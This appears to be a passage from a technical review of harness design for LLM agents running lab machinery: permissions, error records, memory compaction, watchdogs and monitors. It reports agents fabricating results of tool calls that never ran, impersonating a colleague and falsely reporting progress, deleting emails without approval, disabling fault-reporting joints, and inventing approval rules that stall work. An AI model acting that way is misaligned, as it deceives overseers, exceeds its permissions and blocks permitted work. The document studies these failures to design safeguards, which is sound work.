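A permitted command may never reach the machine. APEXA connects to its models through a gateway at Argonne National Laboratory, which can drop a tool call without reporting it. Tripathi and colleagues found that the models then sometimes invented the outcome. When asked to compare two calibrations, the models produced a table of measurements, listed the sizes of the output files and concluded that the files were identical, although the commands had never run and the files did not exist.

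APEXA guards against this by checking the model's text against a record of which tools ran. If a response contains something that looks like a tool call but no tool ran during that turn, the program withholds the answer and asks the model to send the call again. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing ran. The program also has to recognise calls in several formats, because Claude models tended to drift from the format that GPT-5 models used, and a strict program might have missed calls in an unusual format.

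Asking for another attempt is safe here because the program knows that nothing happened, which it wouldn't know after a timeout.

The guard matters most for stop commands. If the gateway drops a request to switch off the heater, the agent may report "heater off" while the block keeps warming. As Tripathi and colleagues describe it, the guard reacts to text that resembles a tool call, so a model that wrote "heater off" without attempting a call might get past it. A separate measurement of the heater's current would catch both errors. It would also show when a command ran but had no effect, which no record of tool calls can show.

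### Using another model as the checker

Some designs have a second agent review the first one's actions. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tried this in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* with two small laboratory heaters. An agent had to keep the heaters' average temperature at a target by choosing the power for each, while a fan blew on one of them throughout to imitate a fault.

One agent judged whether the proposed settings would bring the average temperature closer to the target. Another checked that each heater's power was between 0 and 0.3 watts. When either agent rejected a proposal, further agents revised it. On the real heaters, with GPT-3.5, the temperature check triggered 39 requests for revision and the power check triggered 20.

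After a fixed number of attempts, however, the program applied the best proposal it had, even if no checker had approved it. That may be acceptable for a heater limited to a fraction of a watt. If a command could damage something, the program should instead send nothing or hand control to a simple backup controller when it runs out of attempts. Vyas and Mercangöz include such a fallback in their general design.

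The power check didn't need a language model. Checking that a value is between 0 and 0.3 takes one line of code, and the checking agent's instructions are to pass on the answer from a validation tool. In one place, the agent's prompt gives the upper limit as 30, without a unit. This probably means 30% power, which is 0.3 watts on these heaters, but a model could treat it as 30 watts and approve almost any power level.

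The checks also took time. On the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running on their previous settings in the meantime, so a proposal could be out of date before it was approved. A person's approval can also go out of date, so it should expire after a short time, and the software should take a new reading before acting on it.

Vyas and Mercangöz write that removing the review loop showed how important it was, but they give no scores for a run without it. The closest comparison is a test in their earlier paper, *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024). An agent had to switch a heater off above 27 °C and back on below 25 °C, and they recorded how often its decisions were right before and after review.

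| Model | Right before review | Right after review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Review helped the weaker models considerably, but 62 of GPT-3.5's 169 mistakes remained, even though a basic thermostat follows this rule correctly every time. All four models are old. The "before" and "after" figures come from the same runs, so they don't show what would have happened to the temperature without review.

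Correct decisions weren't enough for good control. After review, 96.1% of GPT-4's decisions were correct, yet the temperature was outside the intended range for about 22 of the 40 minutes, longer than with any other model. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute this to GPT-4's slow answers, because the heater kept following the old command while GPT-4 worked out the next one. An ordinary controller should handle the moment-to-moment heating, and the agent should only be able to change the target temperature.

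### Asking a person to confirm

Lightfall asks the operator a yes-or-no question in the chat before the agent can move a motor farther than a set distance. Shorter moves don't need approval. EAA lets users choose which tools require approval.

Operators may soon approve these requests by habit. None of the teams measured this, but the concern is reasonable. If an agent makes 200 requests a week, one of them harmful, and the operator reads only one in ten properly, the harmful request will get through nine times out of ten. If fixed limits handle 195 of the requests, the operator has only five to read and a much better chance of noticing the harmful one. They could still miss it, so confirmation shouldn't be the only protection against a serious accident.

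The wording of the confirmation question may help the operator catch a needless shutdown. An operator asked only "Switch off the heater?" is likely to say yes quickly, particularly after an alarm. Adding "This will spoil samples worth $20,000. The second thermometer reads 37.1 °C" gives the operator a reason to refuse. The harness should take the reading directly from the thermometer, because an agent that wrongly believes there is a fire risk would write a question that persuades the operator to agree.

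A confirmation system also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Lightfall automatically refuses an outside program's request to connect if the user doesn't approve it within a short time. Refusing by default suits most commands, but if the agent has asked to shut down a machine and nobody answers, the system should hold and call someone else. Forlini (2026) describes one attraction of agents as a microscope that can search for molecules at all hours with no people present. A confirmation system is of little use in that laboratory unless someone is on call.

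Lightfall also lets the agent set devices and abort scans only when a staff member is logged in, not an ordinary user. This makes it easy to record who was responsible for each action. But commands that are safe for an experienced staff member to issue may not be safe for an agent using that person's login overnight. Giving the agent a separate account with fewer rights would avoid the problem. Pandolfi and colleagues say they don't yet have a rigorously tested policy for when the agent can act unattended.

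### Could a restricted agent stop a real accident?

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology, meaning the computers and software that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from other countries published it in December 2025. They also advise that people should remain responsible for safety and that the equipment should have a way to fail safely if the AI goes wrong.

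This is expert guidance, not experimental evidence. It clearly advises against relying on an agent to notice danger and shut a machine down, but it doesn't necessarily rule out letting an agent press a stop button when other protection already exists. The distinction may have legal consequences in Europe, since The Next Web reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027.

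The strongest argument against restricting the agent is that it might be the only one monitoring the machine when a real accident begins. The usual reply is that an independent interlock will handle the dangerous cases and that the agent can always put the machine on a reversible hold. Five invented cases show when that reply is correct.

| Hazard | Interlock | Effect of a hold | Enough protection? |
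|---|---|---|---|
| The heating block overheats | Thermal fuse at 60 °C | Not needed | Yes, if the fuse works |
| A tube leaks where there is no sensor | None | Pauses the pumps | Usually |
| An arm's motor overheats while lifting | Cutoff in the motor | Freezing in place keeps the motor working | Only if the arm can lower its load first |
| A gripper traps someone's hand | Force limit and emergency-stop button | Freezing in place keeps the pressure on | Only because of the interlock |
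| A camera shows smoke, but the block is below 60 °C | None | Keeps the heater powered | No |

The reply works well when the interlock covers the worst hazards and the designers have chosen a suitable hold for each machine. A generic "pause" command isn't enough for the lifting arm, for example. The reply fails for the smoking heater because no interlock responds to the smoke and holding the temperature requires continued power.

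For the heater, the best remedy is a smoke detector that cuts the power directly. Until someone installs one, the agent should have an emergency stop that it can use without permission. Using it would sometimes ruin a batch of samples, and an agent like the one on the robot arm might use it because of an imagined fire risk. To limit the damage, the stop should cut the heater's power but leave the thermometers and camera running, and it should alert a technician, who could restart the block with an ordinary reset.

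## Controlling what the agent reads and remembers about errors

Unlike permissions, the text in an agent's context can affect what it believes about a machine, and whoever writes the harness can change that text. They can control how a fault is first presented to the agent and how much of its own earlier reasoning it sees again. Researchers have tested several of these methods on office and coding agents, but the case for using them with machinery still rests mostly on engineering arguments.

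### One record for one fault

If the heating block's overheating alarm latches at 14:00, an agent that checks every minute will have this line in its context 40 times by 14:39:

`ERROR: heating block 1 over temperature`

The text alone doesn't show whether the block overheated once or 40 times, so the grouping should happen in the driver, which knows where each line came from. The driver could send this instead:

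| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Heating block 1, controller's over-temperature flag |
| First and last seen | 14:00 and 14:39 |
| Count | Flag raised once, read 40 times |
| Latched | Yes, until a technician resets it |
| Measured value | 46.2 °C at 14:00; 37.1 °C at 14:39 on the second thermometer; alarm limit 45 °C |
| Known harmless causes | Someone loaded a warm tray (the block then cools below 40 °C within ten minutes) |
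| Permitted responses | Read either thermometer; hold at 37 °C; ask a technician for a reset |

The count has two numbers because an agent that saw only "40" might treat one event as 40 pieces of evidence. The harmless cause comes with a way to check it because the agent could otherwise dismiss a real fault as a "warm tray".

It also helps to list the agent's own commands since the error first appeared. At Genentech, such a list would have shown the bubble error returning after each retry in the same well.

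These records require someone who knows the machine to write the causes and responses for every error. A careless grouping rule can also hide a new fault inside an old record. To prevent this, a message from a different sensor or with a different error code should start a new record, and the driver should keep the highest and lowest values as well as the latest. The format above is a proposal, and the experiments on repeated evidence support it only indirectly because they used puzzles and documents, not machinery.

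### Chattering and stale alarms

Control rooms had trouble with repeated alarms long before language models existed. The main standard on the subject is ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) issued in 2009 and updated in 2016. ISA has begun a third version. The international counterpart is IEC 62682, and IEC (2022) published its second edition in December 2022.

Nuisance alarms include chattering alarms, which go on, off and on again within a short time, often defined as 60 seconds, and stale alarms, which stay on for more than 24 hours. Dunn and Sands mention reports of more than 100,000 chattering alarms in a day and of a stale alarm that was 13 years old in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*.

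Engineers usually stop chattering with a deadband or a delay. A deadband keeps the alarm on until the reading has moved a set distance back past the limit, and an off-delay keeps it on until the reading has been normal for a set time. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) gives the standard's suggested starting points for temperature, which are a deadband of 1% of the sensor's range and a delay of 60 seconds. On a sensor that covers 0 to 100 °C, an alarm that sounds at 45 °C would then clear only at 44 °C, so a block hovering between 44.9 and 45.1 °C would produce one alarm rather than dozens.

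An on-delay has a more serious drawback, because it holds back the alarm itself and so shortens the time left to respond. If the block is warming by 2 °C a minute, it takes seven and a half minutes to get from the 45 °C alarm to the 60 °C fuse, and a 60-second on-delay leaves only six and a half.

The 40 identical lines came from one alarm that stayed on, because the harness wrote a new line each time it checked. Neither cure would have helped, since the alarm wasn't chattering. The harness should write a line only when something changes.

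Several of the standard's other rules also suit an agent.

| Rule for control rooms | Use with an agent |
|---|---|
| An alarm must need a response; other notices go on a separate list | Keep "tray loaded" in a log the agent can look up, not in every context |
| Each alarm has a documented cause, consequence, response and time to respond | Put these in the error record |
| Operators may hide ("shelve") an alarm only temporarily | Hide a known false alarm for an hour, then show it again |
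| Alarms can depend on the machine's state | Don't report "too cold" for a block that is off on purpose |
| The system logs every change to a limit, with the old and new values | Give the agent that log, so it can see which way its changes are going |

Dunn and Sands also advise engineers to describe an alarm by its probable cause and the next thing likely to go wrong, and to leave the rare catastrophe to a separate hazard study. This is the opposite of what happened on the robot arm. If an operator ignores a high-level alarm on a tank, the expected consequence is that the interlock trips, not that the tank overflows. Likewise, the expected consequence of a hot elbow is that the motor's own cutoff acts, not that a fire starts. This reasoning assumes that the cutoff works or that another alarm would reveal its failure, so it depends on the interlocks described earlier.

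Some of the standard doesn't apply to agents. Its target of about six alarms an hour for each operator reflects the limits of human attention, and a model can read far more. Deleting every alarm over a day old would also be a mistake. Dunn and Sands count all such alarms as nuisances, but Siemens lists broken equipment among their causes, and an agent still needs to know that something is broken.

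The evidence for these rules comes from human operators. Siemens cites a study in which delays, combined with other changes to the settings, cut the alarms that operators received by 45% to 90%. People who get too many alarms tend to ignore them. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* describes a chemical plant where stale alarms often filled three or four pages of the display and operators had trouble noticing new ones. The arm's agent instead gave increasingly alarmed responses. Removing repeated alarms should help with both problems, but for agents that is an inference.

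### Errors that turned into plausible stories

An error can also reach an agent without looking like an error. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal-assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu documented five classes of silent failures, 22 in total, in which something was broken but every automatic indicator looked normal.

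| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: quirks of the operating system | 1 | A text-processing tool crashed on an invalid character and took the monitoring script down for a week |
| B: wrong assumptions about the setup | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| C: errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
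| D: errors turned into false content | 4 | An error message became a news analysis |
| E: skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days |

In the class D example, a nightly job was collecting themes from about 290 notes. One malformed character cut a request short, and the server returned an error. The job's logging function wrote that error to the same output stream as the results, so the next model's input contained the text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" where the findings should have been. That model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest. The most important repair was to send the log messages to a separate stream.

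In another incident, the system saved one of its own alerts in the chat history as an ordinary message. The owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, and the model replied with instructions for giving a scheduling program full access to the disk. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the output looks healthy. One of the four class D cases came from an ordinary fallback script, not from a model's invention. When a model call failed, the script sent out leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that a model had written it.

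The 60-day backup failure may be the most useful case for people who run machines. The operating system was blocking both the backup program and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned no output, and this was recorded in the diagnosis as normal. A temperature log with no alarms can be misread in the same way if the sensor's cable has come loose.

The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks, but the owner found roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading the output. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and judged that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that the checks added afterward would at least partly block 13 from recurring.

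Three of Wu's repairs carry over fairly directly to agents that control machinery. Drivers should report errors in a separate field, because an agent that receives a failed reading as −999 °C may invent an explanation involving extreme cold. Alerts need a label that distinguishes them from user requests. A tool that was denied access should return a different code from one that searched and found nothing. Wu's software goes further and removes alerts from the chat altogether, which wouldn't suit an agent whose job is to respond to them.

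Wu also added warnings against fabrication to the prompts, and labels for the strength of each claim. Certain patterns of fabrication then fell by 53% to 92% in one job, but there was no comparison group. The study covers only one system, which controlled no machinery. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and draft the paper, classified the incidents, and their count excludes failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study.

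### Full record, summary or fresh start

Even a well-written error record can do harm if the agent's notes about it grow with each check. Designers have four main ways to carry information from one check to the next.

| Method | What the agent reads when it wakes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Everything so far | Expensive, and eventually too long |
| Full record with old results cleared | Every action, but only recent results | Old readings are missing |
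| Rolling summary | Its latest account of events | Limits disappear and guesses harden |
| Fresh start | A state file with set headings | Anything without a heading is lost |

The choice of method seems to matter less than one might expect on ordinary measures of success. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested five methods in the same harness on long programming and research tasks, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No method beat asking the agent to summarise its own work, and clearing old results did about as well. Saving the full record to a file that the agent could consult brought no improvement, and one older model did worse with it.

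Salle and colleagues think this is because coding agents leave their progress in files they can reread. An agent controlling a machine can only partly do the same. It can measure the block's current temperature, but it can't find out last night's unless something logged it.

When an agent can look information up again, doing so is often better than remembering it. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) had two small models draw up medication lists from hospital records after a document had been withdrawn or replaced. With short records, every method that maintained a memory used at least twice as many tokens as rereading the current documents. With records of about 10,000 tokens, the memory methods used fewer total tokens than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but rereading only the relevant documents still used the fewest. The main tests showed no clear difference in accuracy. An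 agent has little reason to remember the current state of a heating block, since it is only a few numbers.

Summaries often leave out rules that the agent is meant to follow. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was summarised. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. When a separate program extracted the instructions and attached them to each summary, more than 90% survived. Salle and colleagues found the same problem with stronger models, whose first summary dropped about one of a task's three rules on average.

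When an agent controls a machine, the harness should insert the operating limits into every context from a file the agent can't edit, and should also enforce them in code.

Summaries can also add rules that never existed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined the notes that agents write for themselves when their context fills up. Two small open-weight models invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries. In one case, a request to publish release notes had failed because it named the wrong destination. The model summarised this as a need for "explicit approval" to publish at all, and the agent that took over asked for permission in all four reruns. In a laboratory, an error caused by a misspelt motor name might similarly be summarised as "moving motors needs approval", leaving the equipment idle all night.

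Rates like these add up over a long run. The arm's agent woke about 135 times. If each summary had carried an independent 1.2% risk of inventing a restriction, the chance of at least one would have been about 80%. This is only an illustration, since Chu's tasks were office work and programming.

It isn't clear how much the invented restrictions themselves change behaviour. In Chu's planned test, replacing them with neutral text reduced needless requests for confirmation only from 126 to 119 in 148 runs, which could easily be chance. Changing the prompt was the best way to prevent invented restrictions. When Chu replaced the vague line "Some actions need approval" with an explanation of where such requirements come from, the share of summaries containing invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

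### The tomato's sleep tool and Anthropic's advice

*CLAUDE + SOL*, by @d33v33d0, describes putting Claude in charge of a tomato plant for 100 days with no human backup. Claude kept the plant alive while depending on its own summaries. At the end of each cycle, it calls a "sleep" tool, sets how long it will sleep, and writes down what it observed and did. The harness keeps this summary and discards the rest of the cycle's context.

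The plant survived and bore fruit, so the design can work for months, but there was only one plant and no comparison with another kind of memory. The tool's prompt is for observations and actions, which is better than "summarise the situation". The agent can still record an inference such as "the roots are rotting" as an observation, and the readings that might have contradicted it are removed from the context with everything else.

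In its advice on long-running coding agents, Anthropic distinguishes summarising the context from resetting it. In a reset, the harness clears the context and starts a new agent with a structured handoff file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context. Summaries didn't stop this, so Anthropic's engineers needed resets. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and they dropped resets. They recommend removing parts of a harness one at a time as models improve, to see which are still needed. For an agent that controls machinery, it would be wise to run these tests on a simulator.

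A reset uses more tokens and time, takes extra programming, and depends on the handoff file. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) suggests that this file should hold the current status, completed tasks, failed approaches and why they failed, accuracy figures, and known limitations. Without a record of failed approaches, each new session tries the same dead ends. An entry such as "retrying in the same well made more foam" would have been valuable at Genentech. In Mishra-Sharma's setup, the agent can also edit its own standing instructions, which is reasonable when they govern code but not when they set a motor's limits.

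People also struggle when a handoff gives them too little information. According to Siemens, the operator who came on shift before the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people, had a three-line logbook entry to work from.

Longer notes aren't always better, because agents rewrite them. In *SOLVE*, the robot-arm agent could keep ten notes per task. Once the list was full, it mostly replaced general lessons with accounts of its latest attempt, and its performance stopped improving. In response, the researchers merged the lessons that several separate attempts supported and then froze them. Facts about a machine's normal behaviour should be handled the same way and kept in a separate file from events in the current run.

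### Keeping measurements apart from diagnoses

Outdated memories can make an agent perform worse than having no memory at all. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated a series of tasks in which the right choice later became the wrong one. After the reversal, a system that kept all its memories and treated them as equally valid succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for a system with no memory. A third system, which archived memories and stopped using them once new results contradicted them, succeeded 95% of the time. Simple programs made the choices in these simulations, so the figures measure the memory methods and not a language model's performance.

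Withdrawing a claim requires evidence against it, though, and the robot arm's sensors could never have shown that there were no fractures. An expiry date removes a claim even when nothing can disprove it.

Robot designers already separate evidence from explanation in places. In *EMERGE-Policy* (2026), a failure report lists the observed evidence and any changes of state, and gives a likely cause only when the agent can infer one. A fuller procedure for a machine might go like this:

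1. The harness records each measurement with its sensor, value, unit and time. The agent can't edit these entries.
2. The agent writes its diagnoses in a separate list. Each one cites the reading behind it, names a reading that would count against it and has an expiry time.
3. At each check, the agent receives new readings, the open error records, the machine's fixed limits and the diagnoses that are still in date.
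4. An expired diagnosis goes to an archive unless the agent can support it with a newer reading.
5. The agent may tighten a limit only if a reading taken since the last change shows that the present limit isn't working. Disabling a part needs that and a person's confirmation.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that a model may misreport what it read, so the harness has to do the recording. But the harness can't easily judge whether a citation supports a diagnosis. An agent could cite a real load reading as evidence of "sheared gears", and the citation would pass. People who know the machine should therefore list which sensors can support which diagnoses. If no sensor can support "fracture", the agent may ask a technician about it but can't act on it.

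Nobody appears to have tested this procedure as a whole. Simeon and colleagues proposed several of its rules after the robot-arm run but did not implement them. The closest evidence comes from software, including simulations by Zhou and colleagues and an experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite. In that experiment, merging memories removed the limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Storing a label with each memory stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

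### The procedure applied to a hot motor

Suppose the motor in a robot's elbow gives a warning at 60 °C and cuts its own power at 70 °C. The agent checks it every five minutes. These are some of the checks from one invented night:

| Time | Measurement | What the agent wants to do | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 63 °C, arm held out | Record "hot from holding the arm out" until 02:30, rest the arm and halve the torque limit | Allows it |
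| 02:05 | 61 °C, arm at rest | Lower the torque limit again | Refuses, because the motor is cooling |
| 02:10 | No reading; connection timed out | Record "sheared gear" and disable the elbow | Refuses, because no reading supports it |
| 02:15 | 57 °C, arm at rest | Nothing | Keeps the present limit |
| 02:30 | 48 °C, arm at rest | Nothing | Archives the diagnosis and restores the torque limit |

If the motor had reached 66 °C at 02:05 with the arm at rest, the agent could have lowered the limit again. It should also have called a technician, since a resting motor shouldn't be getting hotter. If the readings hadn't come back at 02:15, the harness should have kept the arm at rest and called someone. Restoring a limit requires a cool reading as well as an expired diagnosis.

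Waiting for a new reading takes up to five minutes, which might be too long for a stalled motor, so protection against heat shouldn't depend on the agent's memory. In *Nori A3*, a stalled joint retries once at full torque, then drops to a lower torque until it receives a new target. Settings stored in each motor also cap its current and torque in case the control program fails. With these protections, an agent can safely forget a correct diagnosis.

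### Faults that only a long record shows

An agent that forgets past errors will miss some warnings. If the elbow overheats once a night for six nights, an agent that starts afresh each time will treat every episode as the first. The harness can prevent this by keeping the error record after the alarm clears, so that the agent reads "raised 6 times in 6 nights". That pattern is a good reason to call a technician, even though each episode was harmless.

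Slow wear is harder to detect because it may never trigger an alarm. Suppose the motor usually reaches 45 °C during a certain lift, and a worn bearing adds 0.2 °C a day. After 50 days it reaches 55 °C, still below the warning threshold. A change of 0.2 °C would be too small to appear in a summary of a single night, and an agent that compared each night with the one before would find nothing wrong.

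An ordinary program can catch this by comparing each reading with a stored baseline. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) proposes this for machines that process long, continuous sheets of material. Its monitor flags a machine whose performance has moved more than two standard deviations from the baseline, and a language model then looks for the cause. If the motor's temperature normally has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the limit is 48 °C, which the average would reach after 15 days.

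The baseline has to stay fixed. If the program used the previous week's average, the temperature would never be much more than 1 °C above it, and the wear would stay hidden. A limit of two standard deviations would flag a healthy motor about one day in 22, so it is better to wait for several high days in a row.

Comparing a machine's readings over months requires the full record of measurements, which can be kept outside the agent's context. One temperature reading a minute for a year is about 526,000 numbers, which fit in a few megabytes. The agent needs only one line from this record, such as "same lift: 45 °C in March, 49 °C this week".

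## Monitoring the agent and restoring the machine

An agent with good records and firm limits can still fail overnight, so something other than the agent has to monitor the machine, and someone has to know how to restart it. The best evidence on monitoring comes from two 2026 studies of agents doing software tasks. The equipment cases below are single incidents, and the restart procedure is engineering advice that nobody has tested with an agent.

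### Why a quiet log can mislead

A status page that turns red when errors arrive works only while the parts can still report them. The robot arm looked healthy for its last 87 minutes because the agent had disabled the joints that could report a fault. A block without power or a crashed driver can also leave a log with no errors.

An agent can also get stuck without producing an error message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each report sounded reasonable, but a monitor that counted finished work would have shown none.

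Output is often the best thing to monitor because a machine that has stopped produces none. Rutgers' *Outage Information* (2022), a log for ocean radar, records an automatic alert triggered on 28 May 2022 because the newest data files were more than 12 hours old. The alert needed no error message from the radar site. On 31 May someone visited the site, found that a safety outlet had tripped, and traced the problem to the backup power supply. The data files were up to date again by that evening, 80 hours after the alert. No AI agent was involved, but the same check would be a suitable way to monitor one.

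The monitor has to count the right output, though. Wang and colleagues scanned the logs of 58 failed runs by one system and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. A monitor that counted answers would have included these. For a machine, it is safer to count something physical, such as finished trays passing a barcode scanner.

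### Signals that don't depend on the agent's account

A small monitoring program for the heating block might track the signals below. It should read the devices directly, and the agent shouldn't be able to change the program's settings. The numbers are only starting points for an invented machine.

| Signal | Source | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Barcode scans of finished trays | None for two hours while trays are waiting | Alert a person |
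| Parts in service | The controller's settings, compared with a list saved at the start | A part is off and nobody approved it | Alert a person |
| Limits changed | The controller's limits, compared with a saved copy | Three changes in the same direction | Alert a person |
| Repeated repairs | The harness's record of tool calls | Three repairs of one part in an hour | Block further repairs and alert a person |
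| Completed checks | The harness's clock | None for 15 minutes | Watchdog restarts the harness |
| Fresh readings | Time of the controller's last valid temperature | None for one minute | Watchdog caps the heater's power |
| Temperature | Second thermometer | Above 50 °C | Watchdog cuts the heater's power |

The watchdog handles the last three because waiting for a person could do harm and the response is the same whatever the cause. The others need judgement. The block may have finished no trays because the scanner is broken, and a technician may have lowered a limit on purpose.

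When fresh readings stop, the watchdog caps the power at the level that normally keeps the block at 37 °C. Cutting the power completely could spoil the samples when the only fault is a loose cable, but without a cap, a controller that wrongly registers "cold" could keep heating the block. The watchdog should also tell someone that it has capped the power.

Too many alerts will make this system useless. A monitor that checks every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so a signal that gives a false warning in 1% of checks will produce about three false alerts a day. Requiring three bad checks in a row before sending an alert helps if the false warnings come from brief glitches, but not if they come from a wrong threshold.

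The agent on the robot arm began a new repair of the hot elbow about every eight minutes, so the rule about repeated repairs would have alerted someone about 16 minutes after the first one, with more than two hours of tightening still to come. But the rule would also have woken someone earlier that night, while the agent was repairing the missing log, which it later fixed by itself. One run isn't enough to tell how often such a rule would disturb people unnecessarily.

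### A watchdog that kept waiting

An ordinary watchdog resets a computer when a regular signal from it stops. This fails if the program that sends the signal keeps running when the rest of the computer has stopped working. Seeking Gradient's *When My AI Agent Diagnosed Its Own Crash*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, describes a small computer with a hardware watchdog that should have rebooted it after one minute without a signal. The computer was out of action for two hours, but the watchdog never reset it. According to the post, the core of the operating system was still sending the signal although no other program could run.

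That is a weak source for what happened inside one computer, but the problem is plausible for any watchdog that takes its signal from the wrong program. The signal should be sent at the end of useful work. For example, the harness could wait until it has fetched a new temperature, received a valid response from the model and saved the result, so that the signal stops if any of those steps hangs. The agent should have no tool for sending the signal.

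The watchdog should be able to restart the harness without interrupting power to the heater, so the harness and heater need separate power supplies. It should also have a restart limit, perhaps two in an hour, after which it holds the machine and calls someone. Otherwise, a program that crashes every time it starts could keep restarting all night.

### Evidence that agents ignored

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs in which teams of language-model agents tried to answer research questions or write programs. For each run, a copy of Claude read the whole log, identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure, and traced what happened next.

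In the 88 question-answering runs, mistakes usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In 40 of all 95 runs, the failure began with a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 25 it began with a fabrication, such as a lookup that never took place, and in 10 with an observation that the agent misread or dropped.

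The logs often contained enough information to catch the mistake.

| What happened before or after the failure began to show | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| The log held evidence against the mistake before the final failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem | 29 |
| A retry, new plan or other response followed | 34 |
| The response fully removed the mistake | 0 |

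(Responses outnumber flags because agents sometimes changed course without anyone identifying a problem.)

In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the contrary evidence and continued anyway. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In another 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it.

One system had a loop detector that fired fairly often. The plans that followed changed the agent's next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. After an alert about repeated repairs, someone or something therefore has to examine the agent's diagnosis, because telling the agent to try something else may leave that diagnosis unchanged.

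Claude also judged which controls could have seen each mistake and reached it. Several controls could apply to the same run.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Possible version for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% | A program compares the diagnosis with every sensor |
| A task description and limits fixed at the start | 67% | A written list of the permitted actions for that night |
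| Checking a belief against the environment before acting | 43% | A new reading before any shutdown |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 40% | An alert when output stops |
| A recorded source for each stored fact | 38% | A reading cited for each diagnosis |
| Human review | 33% | A technician on call |

The right-hand column is an engineering interpretation, not part of the study. The percentages are also judgements, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. No person has yet checked a sample of the labels, although the mistake Claude picked was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the question-answering runs.

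A bigger limitation for assessing needless stops is that all 95 runs failed, so the study can't show how often a separate judge would have interrupted a run that was going well. It also provides little evidence about physical consequences, because in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

### Waiting for an agent to recover

Interrupting an agent too soon is also a risk, because agents fix many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,403 errors made by agents using desktop programs and websites. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in the main set of computer tasks and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the first set and three in the second, but the slowest took 78.

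On the main set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. Models released since then may do better. Recovering from only some errors didn't seem to help much. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

If a supervisor had stepped in at every error on the main set, more than half of those interventions would have been unnecessary. It is unknown how much harm they would have done, because the researchers observed the agents without intervening. An unnecessary intervention could waste a few seconds or stop a repair that was about to work.

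The researchers built a program to predict, as soon as an error occurred, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the model, it flagged between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent never fixed. About three in ten of its warnings were for errors that the agent later fixed. That might be accurate enough to decide which software jobs a person checks first, but not to decide whether to leave a hot motor running.

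Steps can also take longer on a machine. In these tasks, a step was usually a click or some typing. An agent that checks the heating block every five minutes and acts once per check needs ten minutes for two steps, but the warming block in the earlier example would reach its fuse temperature seven and a half minutes after the alarm. The agent can have two or three attempts while the block is on a safe hold. While the temperature is climbing, the limit should depend on the time left before damage.

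### The tomato plant's outage

Sometimes the agent stops working at the same time as the equipment. This happened while Claude was tending a tomato plant for 100 days, in an experiment that the developer Martin DeVido started in Boise, Idaho, on 24 November 2025. Claude controlled a light, a heat mat, two fans, a water pump and a humidifier.

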